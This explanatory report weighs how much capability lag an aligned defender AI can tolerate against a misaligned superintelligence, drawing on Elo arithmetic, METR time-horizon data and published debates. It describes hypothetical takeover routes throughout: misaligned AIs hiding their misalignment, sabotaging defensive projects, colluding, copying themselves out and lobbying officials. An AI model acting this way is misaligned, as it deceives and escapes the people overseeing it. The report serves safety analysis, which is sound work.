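# How Large a Capability Lag Aligned Defender AI Can Tolerate Against a Misaligned Superintelligence

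## What a tolerable lag is

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at almost every kind of intellectual work. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that people did not intend and would not accept, and one worry in AI safety is that such a system would try to take control of the world. One proposed protection is a second AI system that is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals of the people it works for. It would help them detect attacks, block them and repair the damage. The aligned system may well be the weaker of the two, because making a system trustworthy can take time and reduce its capability (the alignment tax), and a developer that skips this work can move ahead. Researchers disagree about how much weaker the aligned system can be and still protect people. Some think almost any shortfall is fatal, while others think people can make up for a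 modest one with their greater resources.

In this report, the attacker is the misaligned system, and the defender is the aligned system together with the people and institutions it works for. Those people matter because at the start they hold most of the world's resources, including its data centers, power grids, banks and armies. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, an essay on wars between advanced AI systems, treats the contest as a trade-off between intelligence and material. Suppose two AIs each direct a fleet of drones, and the less intelligent one needs extra drones to make the match even. If it needs only a few, the defender's initial wealth makes even a very smart attacker less of an immediate threat, but if it needs thousands, that wealth does little to offset the attacker's advantage.

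*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post on the same case, lists money, manpower, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of authorities as things a defending AI might have and its opponent might lack. But the defending AI would have to obey the law, since its owners answer for what it does. The attacker can copy itself onto hacked servers and hire people with stolen money, while the defender may need the owner's permission to use those servers. Besides a sudden assault, the post describes a slow takeover, in which an AI system works its way into the economy and gathers power before it strikes. In that case, people could lose much of their material advantage before they knew there was a conflict.

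*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* says that many aligned systems might together defeat the most powerful system if its capability is "not too much higher" than that of the next best. The tolerable lag is an attempt to quantify the largest gap at which the aligned systems could still win.

### The chance demanded

The capability lag, L, is how far the defender is behind the attacker. The tolerable lag is the largest L at which the defender's chance of preventing takeover, P(L), is at least some required level p, assuming that P(L) falls as L grows. Two people who agree on every fact about AI and war can therefore give different answers if one accepts a 50% chance and the other requires 99%.

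Chess has a simple formula that makes this concrete. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If the stronger player is D points ahead, that player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

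| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Expected score of the weaker player | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 to 1 |

If we ignore draws, the formula can be rearranged to give the largest lag at which a player still wins with probability p: 400 × log₁₀((1 − p)/p). A player content to win a quarter of the time can be 191 points behind. For even odds the tolerable lag is zero, and for a 90% chance of winning it is −382, meaning the player must be 382 points ahead.

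In a game that treats both sides alike, a defender that lags at all has worse than even odds. To be reasonably safe, a weaker defender needs an advantage other than skill. For illustration, if its resources and position were worth 600 rating points, it could be 218 points behind in skill and still have a 90% chance of winning. For a 99% chance, it would need to be about 200 points ahead in skill, even with the 600-point advantage.

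Part of any such bonus or penalty is the offense-defense balance, which is how much effort an attack takes compared with the effort of stopping it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on computer security, traces the idea to military studies, where it refers to the investment each side needs for victory. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a shift toward defense makes harm less likely and less severe, and a shift toward offense does the reverse. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) distinguishes versions of the concept that concern stability, the extent of damage, coercion and difficulty, and concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable. "Preventing takeover" can also be defined in several ways, and the choice of definition changes the tolerable lag as much as the choice of p does.

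### Four standards of success

*Defeating the attacker* is the most demanding standard, because the defender has to block the attack and then find and shut down every working copy of the system behind it. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic ways to eliminate an AI that has spread around the globe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the whole internet, and specialized AI tools that hunt it down. Vermeer judged that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. If nothing can clear a hostile program off the world's computers, even a defender with no capability lag fails by this standard.

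*Stopping the takeover* asks for less. The attacker may survive somewhere, so long as it never gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, such a lead is relative to circumstances: a technology that could have dominated the world of the year 1000 might be inadequate now. A defender can therefore help itself by making the world harder to conquer, even if it never catches up. (An attacker that destroyed humanity and itself along with it would never have controlled anything, so stopping the takeover has to include preventing that outcome too.)

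Chess again shows how much the first two standards can differ. At a gap of 200 points, the weaker player's expected score is 0.24, which could mean 24 wins and no draws in 100 games, or no wins and 48 draws. At that lag, a defender that must win succeeds at most 24% of the time, while one that only has to avoid losing succeeds between 24% and 48% of the time.

But a draw leaves the attacker free to try again. If the defender has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has only a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row. To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, it needs about a 99% chance on each, which requires an Elo advantage of about 790 points instead of 382. A tolerable lag is therefore hard to interpret without a stated period of time.

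The third standard is *surviving with heavy losses*. The attack kills a great many people, but enough people and industry survive to deny the attacker control and rebuild. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* distinguishes three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough to outlast a global one. A defender that fails at the first two layers may still succeed at the third, where some protections, such as stored food, do not depend on having the better AI. The tolerable lag is therefore larger under this standard, but it is unclear how much larger, because an intelligent attacker, unlike an asteroid, can search for survivors.

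The last standard is *making an attack too risky to try*, and it depends on the attacker's alternatives as much as on the defender's strength. Suppose success is worth 1 to the attacker, failure 0, and leaving things as they are is worth w. An attacker that weighs its odds will strike only when its chance of success exceeds w. If w is 0.9, a defender with slightly more than a 10% chance of winning can deter it, and in an even game that defender could be about 380 points behind. If w is 0.1, the defender needs a 90% chance and has to be about 380 points ahead.

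*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites reasoning by the philosopher Toby Ord that suggests w could be low. He argues that a model that expects its developer to replace it soon cannot wait for a sure win, and may turn on people at the first slim chance of success. Such a model would accept odds that a more secure one would refuse. However, some deterrents may work well even against a more intelligent attacker. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened, partly because states can cut their command systems off from outside networks. But that argument is about deterrence between states, and nuclear weapons would deter an AI system only if it depended on something they could destroy.

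### Months, computing power and discoveries

Elo ratings are calculated from records of games, and AI systems have no record of fighting for control of the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, still gave rough ratings to countries at war, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland. These ratings are judgments about known outcomes rather than measurements. Time is a more natural unit for the lag between AI systems.

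A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach where the leader is now. The same lead is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. Kokotajlo argued that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world, and that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months would be enough.

Another measure of lag is the idea lead, the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. In a toy model of Kokotajlo's, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret discoveries is ahead even if the others together discover more. A small idea lead can still mean a long lag in time. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, as Kokotajlo notes, but needed four more years to build its first bomb.

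The lag can also be measured in computing power, either as how many times more of it one side has or as how much extra the defender would need to make up for a weaker model. Converting this into a lag in skill requires knowing how much computing power offsets a given difference in skill. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* compares two companies, one with the smarter AI and the other with ten times the computing power, and leaves open which would make faster progress in AI research.

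### From months to capability

Months are easier to convert, thanks to work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers assembled 170 tasks that take humans between one second and 30 hours, timed professionals on most of them and had AI systems attempt them all. For each system, they then fitted a curve of its chance of success against task length. Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

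If horizons double every T months, a system that is m months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(m/T). At the 2026 pace, a three-month lag shortens the horizon by a factor of about 1.8, and a six-month lag by about 3.2. At the older pace, the factors are 1.3 and 1.8, so by this measure a six-month lag then was about as bad as a three-month lag is now.

A rough calculation turns these factors into success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a system completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes 50% of the time, which determines how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. If that slope still holds, on tasks that the leader completes 50% of the time, a follower three months behind at the 2026 pace would succeed 36–39% of the time, and one six months behind would succeed 24–29% of the time.

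METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift both systems together and leave the ratio between them unchanged. Comparing two particular systems is harder. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, the upper bound for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate, a wider margin than a three-month lag.

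None of this is yet a forecast of who would win. The factors of 1.8 and 3.2 happen to equal the score ratios for 100 and 200 Elo points, but three months would correspond to 100 points only if the odds of winning rose in direct proportion to the time horizon. METR's tests cannot show whether the odds do, because the tests mostly set a system against a task rather than an opponent that adapts. They also leave out how many copies each side can run and what else it owns.

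The tasks also cover a narrow range, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's 2026 update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A defender three months behind at writing code could be much further behind at strategy or persuasion, or not behind at all, and the gap may change as both systems improve.

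Most importantly, the factor leaves out the offense-defense balance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example from biology, where an AI system that predicts protein behavior very well may still not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker system. In a field like that, a defender could lose even with more capable AI than the attacker has.

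## The view that defenders need parity or close to it

One argument for parity starts from the idea that stopping an attack takes the same knowledge as carrying one out. Chris van Merwijk stated it explicitly in *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* (2022), a short post answering people who say the world can simply avoid building dangerous AI. His thesis is that aligned AI can defend people against misaligned AI indefinitely only if it has broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against. Given the same resources as the attacker, it must be able to do all the damage the attacker could.

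Van Merwijk supported the thesis with two comparisons. Terrorists and the security services that fight them both need to shoot well, and both look for weak points, which terrorists exploit and security services protect. The services also need some skills that terrorists don't, such as tracking suspects, but terrorists seem to need few skills that the services don't. In computer security, hackers and the professionals who keep them out have to understand the same operating systems and networks. Hackers can become useful defenders if their motives change, and the professionals could write malware if they wanted to.

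Van Merwijk's underlying reason is that both sides need an accurate picture of the same domain and must search it for vulnerabilities. A defender could skip the search if it could wait for an attack and then repair the damage, but not if one failure would be fatal. Lopsided conflicts also include fights on even terms. A large army and a guerrilla force have different strategies, but when their soldiers meet, both need marksmanship, tactics and coordination.

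Van Merwijk conceded an exception. An attacker has to find only one vulnerability, while a defender has to make sure that none exists, but the defender may be able to do this with a few general measures that block whole classes of attack, without knowing the individual attacks. One example is formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to lack certain kinds of flaw. Writing such software takes very different skills from hacking.

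### From the same skills to the same level

The thesis is about which capabilities a defender needs, and van Merwijk allowed that the defender might need more or less of each than the attacker has. He still concluded that people cannot build weak AI to defend against strong AI. The two comparisons don't establish this. Security services have far more people and money than terrorists do, and a state survives most of the attacks it fails to stop, so their record is weak evidence about a defender much less skilled than its opponent. Van Merwijk described the post as not well argued and said the thesis might be too strong.

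To get from the thesis to parity, we need the further claim that a defender that is somewhat behind will miss something fatal. It is convenient to express this with the lag counted in discoveries, as an idea lead. Suppose the leader is n discoveries ahead, and each one has an independent chance q of opening a route to takeover that the follower would fail to block. The chance that none of them does is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the largest idea lead that leaves the defender safe with probability p is

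$$n = \frac{\ln p}{\ln(1-q)}$$

If q is 1%, a defender that wants a 90% chance of safety can be about ten discoveries behind, and one that wants 99% can be only one behind. If q is 0.1%, the figures are about 105 and ten. A defender therefore needs near parity if dangerous discoveries are common or if people insist on a very high chance of safety. General countermeasures help by lowering q, since they can block an attack that nobody on the defender's side has thought of.

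### Three months or six

In July 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated how closely the defender's capability must match the attacker's. He had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over, and was responding to an essay by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who argued that defensive technology could make such a takeover much harder. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, such as the release of a bioweapon, and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could get the countermeasures in place quickly enough.

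However, he feared that aligned AIs six months behind would lose, because he expected AI to be improving very fast by then. The stronger system might think of a strategy that the defenders had missed, or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures.

Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the period of fastest progress. At least one of them would also need aligned AI, which he considered unlikely in a race because he expected the alignment tax to set a company back by more than three months. If both estimates are right, a company that aligns its AI falls too far behind for that AI to help, unless the company starts ahead or its rivals slow down too.

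These figures depend on the pace of progress. A six-month lead would match the 30-year industrial lead in Kokotajlo's 2019 argument if AI progress were 60 times faster than industrial progress was, and a three-month lead would match it if AI progress were 120 times faster.

Replying to Kokotajlo, the researcher Tom Davidson wrote that a six-month delay "seems fine", because both taking over and building physical infrastructure on a large scale would take years. If Davidson is right, having only one company align its AI is less of a problem, since that company doesn't need to be in the lead. Davidson therefore saw Buterin's view as a reason not to merge all the leading AI projects into one.

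The two disagree mainly about how long an attack takes. Suppose the attacker needs two years to build the factories and robots for a takeover. A defender six months behind reaches the attacker's starting level 18 months before the build-up is finished. If the whole attack takes four months, the defender reaches that level two months after it ends.

A slow takeover can still be dangerous, because people may not recognize it as an attack. Kokotajlo expected the leading company to use its lead against its rivals, by merging with them or driving them out of business with better products. In that case the aligned system might never get the chance to catch up. People might also build the attacker's factories for it, believing that it worked for them. By the end of *AI 2027*, the misaligned system controls a huge force of robots and drones made in the United States and China. Kokotajlo pointed out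 that a country like France would have to defeat that army as well as have computers and a power grid that the system couldn't hack. He accepted that Buterin's measures could prevent an instant, total victory, which is a much lower standard than preventing the takeover.

Kokotajlo gave an even longer estimate of how long alignment takes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He said that aligning a superintelligence would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year. A developer that started with no lead and spent a year on alignment while its rivals kept going would end up a year behind, twice the six-month lag that worried him in 2025. At the doubling time that METR measured in 2026, a system that is a year behind has a time horizon about a tenth as long.

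He proposes holding the leaders back through an agreement in which the United States and China would slow down, publish their research and let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities. He told 80,000 Hours that he was mostly not worried about terrorists and criminals who use AI, because defenders could have better AI and more money. But he thought even those defenders might be unable to stop a well-designed pathogen.

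### Why parity might not be enough

Some AI alignment researchers use the strategy-stealing assumption, which implies that parity would be enough. The assumption is that whatever a misaligned AI does to gain money or power, people with an equally capable aligned AI can do something similar. Since people start with most of the world's resources, they would keep most of them.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that in many scenarios even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop bad ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the good AGIs may lack the resources they need. More capability would not necessarily fix any of these problems, so a defender could face them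 even with no capability lag.

Chess ratings can illustrate how these handicaps affect the tolerable lag. If together they amounted to a 200-point Elo disadvantage, the defender would need to be 200 points ahead in skill for even odds and 582 points ahead for a 90% chance of winning.

The distrust would be reasonable if van Merwijk is right. An AI able to do as much damage as the attacker could itself cause a catastrophe, and its owners would have to give it access to networks, laboratories or weapons without being certain that it was aligned. Testing might not reassure them because, as Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, an intelligent system that is misaligned may realize this and hide it until it no longer has to. So people might keep restrictions on an aligned AI because they couldn't tell it apart from a misaligned one.

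Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options were extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that people could not correct or shut down, or building a huge defense system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. Byrnes considered all of them unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively.

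A defender can also lose with AI as good as the attacker's, because a defense has to exist before the attack and having the technology doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it. Commenting under Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about misaligned AI, asked why no one had made an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before cases occurred. He also noted that the Covid-19 pandemic had not led governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in defenses. These examples show neglect rather than technical failure, and people might take a threat to everyone's survival more seriously.

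### What the law costs a defender

The strategy-stealing assumption also runs into the law, because a defender that has to obey it can't copy an attacker's crimes.

How much the law restricts the defender depends on who runs it. The forum post that raised this problem compares several possible operators. A private security company could protect its clients' computers but could do little on anyone else's. An AI working for the police would have wider powers, but only within one country and only once someone had broken the law. If the attacker could gain power entirely through persuasion and legal business deals, the police would have no grounds to stop it. An army could act abroad, but normally not against its own citizens, and the country where it acted might treat the operation as an act of war. A secret service would run the same risk if someone discovered its operation.

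The attacker's owners could also object. They may not believe their system is dangerous, or they may want it to take over because they think it would govern better than people do. A defender that needs their permission would then have to wait for a crime before it could act.

Governments could relax these rules for defensive AI. But the new powers might threaten people's freedom, and legislators are unlikely to grant them before the public understands the danger. If the defender broke the law instead, it could face a backlash from the people it was trying to protect. If the backlash were strong enough, the defender could continue only by taking control itself.

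### What the law gives a defender

The law also gives the defender advantages that answer at least part of each of these objections. A lawful defender can raise money, hire staff and buy computing power openly. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that their owners could declare to inspectors. It also reports Kokotajlo's argument that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open ones. The estimate is part of a case that countries could verify an agreement to slow down, but it also implies that an attacker in hiding would have to use the remaining 1% or steal time on machines whose owners might notice.

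If attack is easier than defense, the defender can partly compensate by working with the people who own the targets, who can let it inspect their code, repair their systems and install general countermeasures. Companies, police forces, armies and courts can also cooperate, so the defender isn't limited to the powers of any one of them. Operating openly could also reduce distrust, because a government could grant an AI narrow powers and extend them gradually under court supervision. However, this takes time, and a good record is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned system would behave just as well until it was ready to attack.

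In the 2025 exchange with Kokotajlo and others, Davidson argued that legal institutions also help people make deals. If several misaligned AIs were plotting together, people could offer one a reward for exposing the rest, and a contract would make the offer credible. The AIs could not use courts to enforce their promises to each other, and each would know the others were willing to lie and break the law. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after seizing power.

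Lukas Finnveden, another participant, doubted that people would credibly offer enough. Finnveden also thought the AIs could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so they wouldn't need to rely on promises. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals and that people might not be, but noted that only a few people would have to make the offer.

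All of these legal advantages depend on people treating the attacker as an outlaw. In *AI 2027*, the company that built the misaligned AI trusts it, and so does the US government. It can use the same data centers, budgets and officials that a lawful defender would count on. Kokotajlo wrote that misaligned AIs in this position would be "the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards". A defender even slightly behind would then have no obvious way to make up the difference. Against an attacker hiding on stolen servers, a defender has many more advantages to offset a lag, so the case for strict parity is weaker.

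## The view that a modest lag is survivable

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the essay Kokotajlo was answering, is the best-known argument that a defender can be somewhat behind and still protect people. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are, although medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and even aging by 2029. He argued that a world capable of those cures would also have much better protection against attack.

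He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters by then. This is a far smaller job than remaking the economy, so an AI too weak for the larger job might still manage it. If he is right, the defender's ability to do its own task matters more than the exact size of the attacker's lead.

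Buterin applies the same reasoning to advice, arguing that a person has little chance alone against a superhuman persuader but a much better one with the help of a loyal AI only slightly weaker than the persuader. Since giving everyone such an adviser would take a long time, he would settle at first for giving one to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

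He never specifies how much weaker "slightly" means, but he says defense becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case as a sudden leap, such as a new algorithm or a hundredfold increase in computing power, that lets one developer find all the remaining improvements before anyone else. He therefore wants AI technology to spread and opposes the idea that a well-meaning company should race to get ahead of everyone.

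### Attacks that might partly fail

Buterin accepts that a war fought with AI-designed diseases would be extremely dangerous for people, even with good defenses. But he argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position may not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part.

This depends on what a failed attack would cost the AI. Suppose, as before, that success is worth 1 to the attacker and leaving things as they are is worth w. If a failed attack leaves it with v, it gains from attacking only when its chance of success is above

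$$\frac{w - v}{1 - v}$$

If an attacker values success at 1 and not attacking at w = 0.9, it needs a 90% chance of success to justify an attack when failure would leave it with nothing, but only a 50% chance when failure would still leave it with 0.8. The risk of partial failure therefore deters an attacker only if people can penalize it for trying.

Defenders may find it harder to deter a misaligned AI as it improves. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between people and an AI that no longer needs them and doesn't care about them. People can end up better off than they were before AI only if the damage they could do, as a fraction of the AI's potential output, exceeds the share of resources they need to live as well as before. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands,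 people need a tenth of them, so they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output. If that output doubles and the damage they can do stays the same, the fraction halves. The damage defenders can threaten therefore has to grow with the attacker's potential output, which is harder for a defender that is falling further behind.

### Three preconditions

Buterin sets three conditions for protecting more than a few well-prepared enthusiasts:

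- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the attacker doesn't control all of them.
- The attacker can't hack the defenses of every country or city at once.
- The attacker doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

He thinks the first condition may or may not hold. Some police forces are centralized and others are local, and governments could all come to depend on one supplier, such as the software company Palantir, or choose locally developed and open-source systems. He expects critical software to become very hard to hack and AI advisers to help people resist propaganda, so he rejects the common view that the other two conditions can't be met.

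These conditions are about the defender's independence and don't set a maximum lag. Even a defender with no lag would fail if the attacker already ran the defender's army and police. Still, a larger lag makes hacking and propaganda harder to resist.

Kokotajlo doubts that any independent defender would be left, because he expects the leading company to have absorbed or ruined its rivals by then. The AI advisers would have to come from a company whose AI was both trustworthy and nearly as good as the leader's, and *AI 2027* contains no such company. Its leading Chinese developer might come close in skill, but it has raced just as hard, so its AI is misaligned too, and American leaders would have no reason to trust it. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the advisers, since nobody could do so before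 2028 and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

Finnveden suggested that a government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this but predicted that it wouldn't, because it would fall behind in its race with China, officials would already believe that the leading AI was aligned, and the AI would lobby against the idea. These are predictions about politics, and Buterin argues that people can still choose differently. Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI. The two disagree more about whether an independent defender will exist than about whether it could survive a small lag, although Kokotajlo fears that even a six-month lag would be too much.

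### Defenses that the attacker builds

Even if people want protective technology, they may have to get it from the attacker. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that in *AI 2027* the best AIs all belong to one coalition, so they would also develop the defenses. They could fail to produce a defense that would block the takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Having hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data, and the systems could share the same flaws.

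Davidson thought people might catch this kind of sabotage. A developer could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts listed an excellent idea the AI had missed, the developer would have some evidence of misalignment and could train the AI to stop holding back. Davidson admitted that the company in the scenario probably wouldn't make the effort.

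Kokotajlo replied that the AI could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. Some people would be suspicious, but they couldn't persuade enough others that the gaps proved bad intent. He compared this to the public's failure to make OpenAI adopt reforms that would keep it from gaining too much power. Finnveden objected that an AI company has far more power over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true of a company united in distrusting its AI, but he had in mind one whose leaders trusted it.

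An independent aligned AI could help even if it were less capable than the misaligned one, since finding a fault in a filter or a program may take less skill than improving the design. But a fault that a more capable system deliberately hid could be much harder to find than an accidental one.

### Armoring the sheep or hunting the wolves

Independent defenders would still have to decide what to build. Buterin wants more technology that makes people and infrastructure harder to hurt ("armor the sheep") and less that finds and eliminates every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"). Eliminating every attacker would probably require universal surveillance under one dominant power. Rival states wouldn't accept this, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

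Armor should also depend less on matching the attacker's skill than hunting the attacker does. A defender who hunts has to find a system that hides and changes its plans in response. An air filter can trap an engineered virus as well as a natural one, and the people who install it can test it beforehand and don't need to know who made the virus or why. Van Merwijk allowed this exception for general countermeasures. Skill still matters, because the attacker can look for a way around the filter.

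Kokotajlo also prefers armor where people have the choice, but thinks they often don't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that the most powerful AIs have to be aligned, though people might be able to tolerate weaker misaligned ones.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) compares detection to a burglar alarm, which he thinks protects a house better than the lock does. A person who wants an AI's help with a weapon needs to get past its refusals only once but has to escape detection on every request. This helps defenders against human criminals, but a more capable AI would also be better at hiding. If defenders can stop some threats only by searching for them, the tolerable lag depends largely on how well a weaker defender can search.

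Defending against one threat can also make another more likely. The Course Correct, an essay series on the offense-defense balance, gives an invented example in which a country builds walls against an invasion by one neighbor. Another neighbor has contagious biological weapons but has never used them because it fears the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear and so make a biological attack more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI research meant for defense may also speed up the development of attacks.

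### Defenses that come too late

Yudkowsky's objection that people usually build defenses too late also applies to armor, and computer security offers further examples. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), critical infrastructure can run on unpatched software for years or even decades, though frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser are less exposed. Barak cites MD5, a method of making digital fingerprints of files. Its weaknesses were public in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

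Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. But he argues that *AI 2027* assumes a world where AI can build things at tremendous speed, which would also speed up installation. That would solve the labor shortage, but people could still neglect to order the work. Barak is more hopeful because governments quickly imposed harsh restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. However, they did so only once the disease was already spreading.

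People would also need defenses against several dangerous technologies at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives this as a reason for pessimism about defensive technology, which would have to work well enough in every relevant domain. A reader commenting on Barak's essay made a similar objection with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Stopping it would have taken finite knowledge and resources, but far more than people could have put together in a few years.

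### Using a majority of the resources

A defender might also make up for a lag with greater resources. The usual argument for this is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with an equally capable AI can match whatever a misaligned one does to gain power. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagined that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. He divided the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much as the AI, and people as a whole should keep 99% of the influence.

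Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is about flexible influence over the long-run future, meaning influence that people can decide later how to use. He described the assumption as not really true but close enough to be a useful starting point.

The argument fails if the AI uses its resources better. If its resources double every six months while people's double every year, people's 99-to-1 advantage halves each year and is gone after about six and a half years. If the doubling times are one month for the AI and two months for people, the advantage lasts about 13 months. The assumption can't justify a lag, because it already requires comparable ability. But a large majority of the resources does give a weaker defender time to catch up or to stop the attacker.

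Copying an opponent's strategy can fail even when both sides are equally capable. Christiano gives the example of a minority that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, which a majority that wants the world to survive can't copy. He also notes that an AI with 1% of the resources could end up with about 10% of the influence if it spent everything on shaping the future while people spent only a tenth of what they had. In a comment, Wei Dai added that people may be unable to copy a complex strategy because they can't understand it. This would limit even a very capable aligned AI if it had to follow human judgment.

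Christiano also observed that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying its strategy. This is a better argument for tolerating a lag. The owners of 99% of the world's resources might be able to cut off an AI's money and electricity without being as clever as it is, if they recognized the threat and agreed to act.

Barak's version of the argument, like the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, depends on relative power. He measures intelligence roughly in computing power and argues that people can survive a misaligned superintelligence as long as far more computing power goes into defense than into attack. An individual aligned AI could then be weaker than the attacker, if computing power can make up for the difference. But he said in the comments that the misaligned systems must be "completely dominated" overall, with a gap like that between the American and North Korean nuclear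 arsenals rather than the American and Russian ones.

### Several attackers together

People might lose their majority if several misaligned AIs cooperated. Finnveden thought that misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would probably work together to overthrow people and divide the spoils. They might also cooperate more easily than people do. Christiano suggested that AIs with clearly defined goals could agree on an exact compromise, whereas people often don't yet know what they want.

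Davidson answered that people can offer deals too. Another participant imagined people offering one of three AIs 80% of all future resources to help defeat the other two. If the AIs expected a 90% chance of succeeding together and would then share equally, each could expect 30%. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would do better to accept the offer if it thought people had more than a 37.5% chance of both winning and keeping their promise. Davidson noted that an AI might accept a much smaller share if it valued additional resources less the more it had.

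People would also need the AI to keep its side of the deal. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that they couldn't enforce or verify the agreement, and that a superintelligence would betray them once they were no longer useful. Mohseni makes the more general point that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. A binding arrangement is therefore more likely to work if people make it while they can still halt the AI's development.

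Even an AI that honestly informed on others might not help much. Finnveden expected that, at some level of capability, people would probably be unable to tell which AIs were misaligned. Davidson thought some evidence would still be clear, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company's computers, or experiments showing that it knew an answer and withheld it. A weaker aligned AI could help people examine such evidence, but a capable conspiring AI might choose a plan too complicated for another AI to explain to people.

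## The view that the advantage of superior intelligence has no limit

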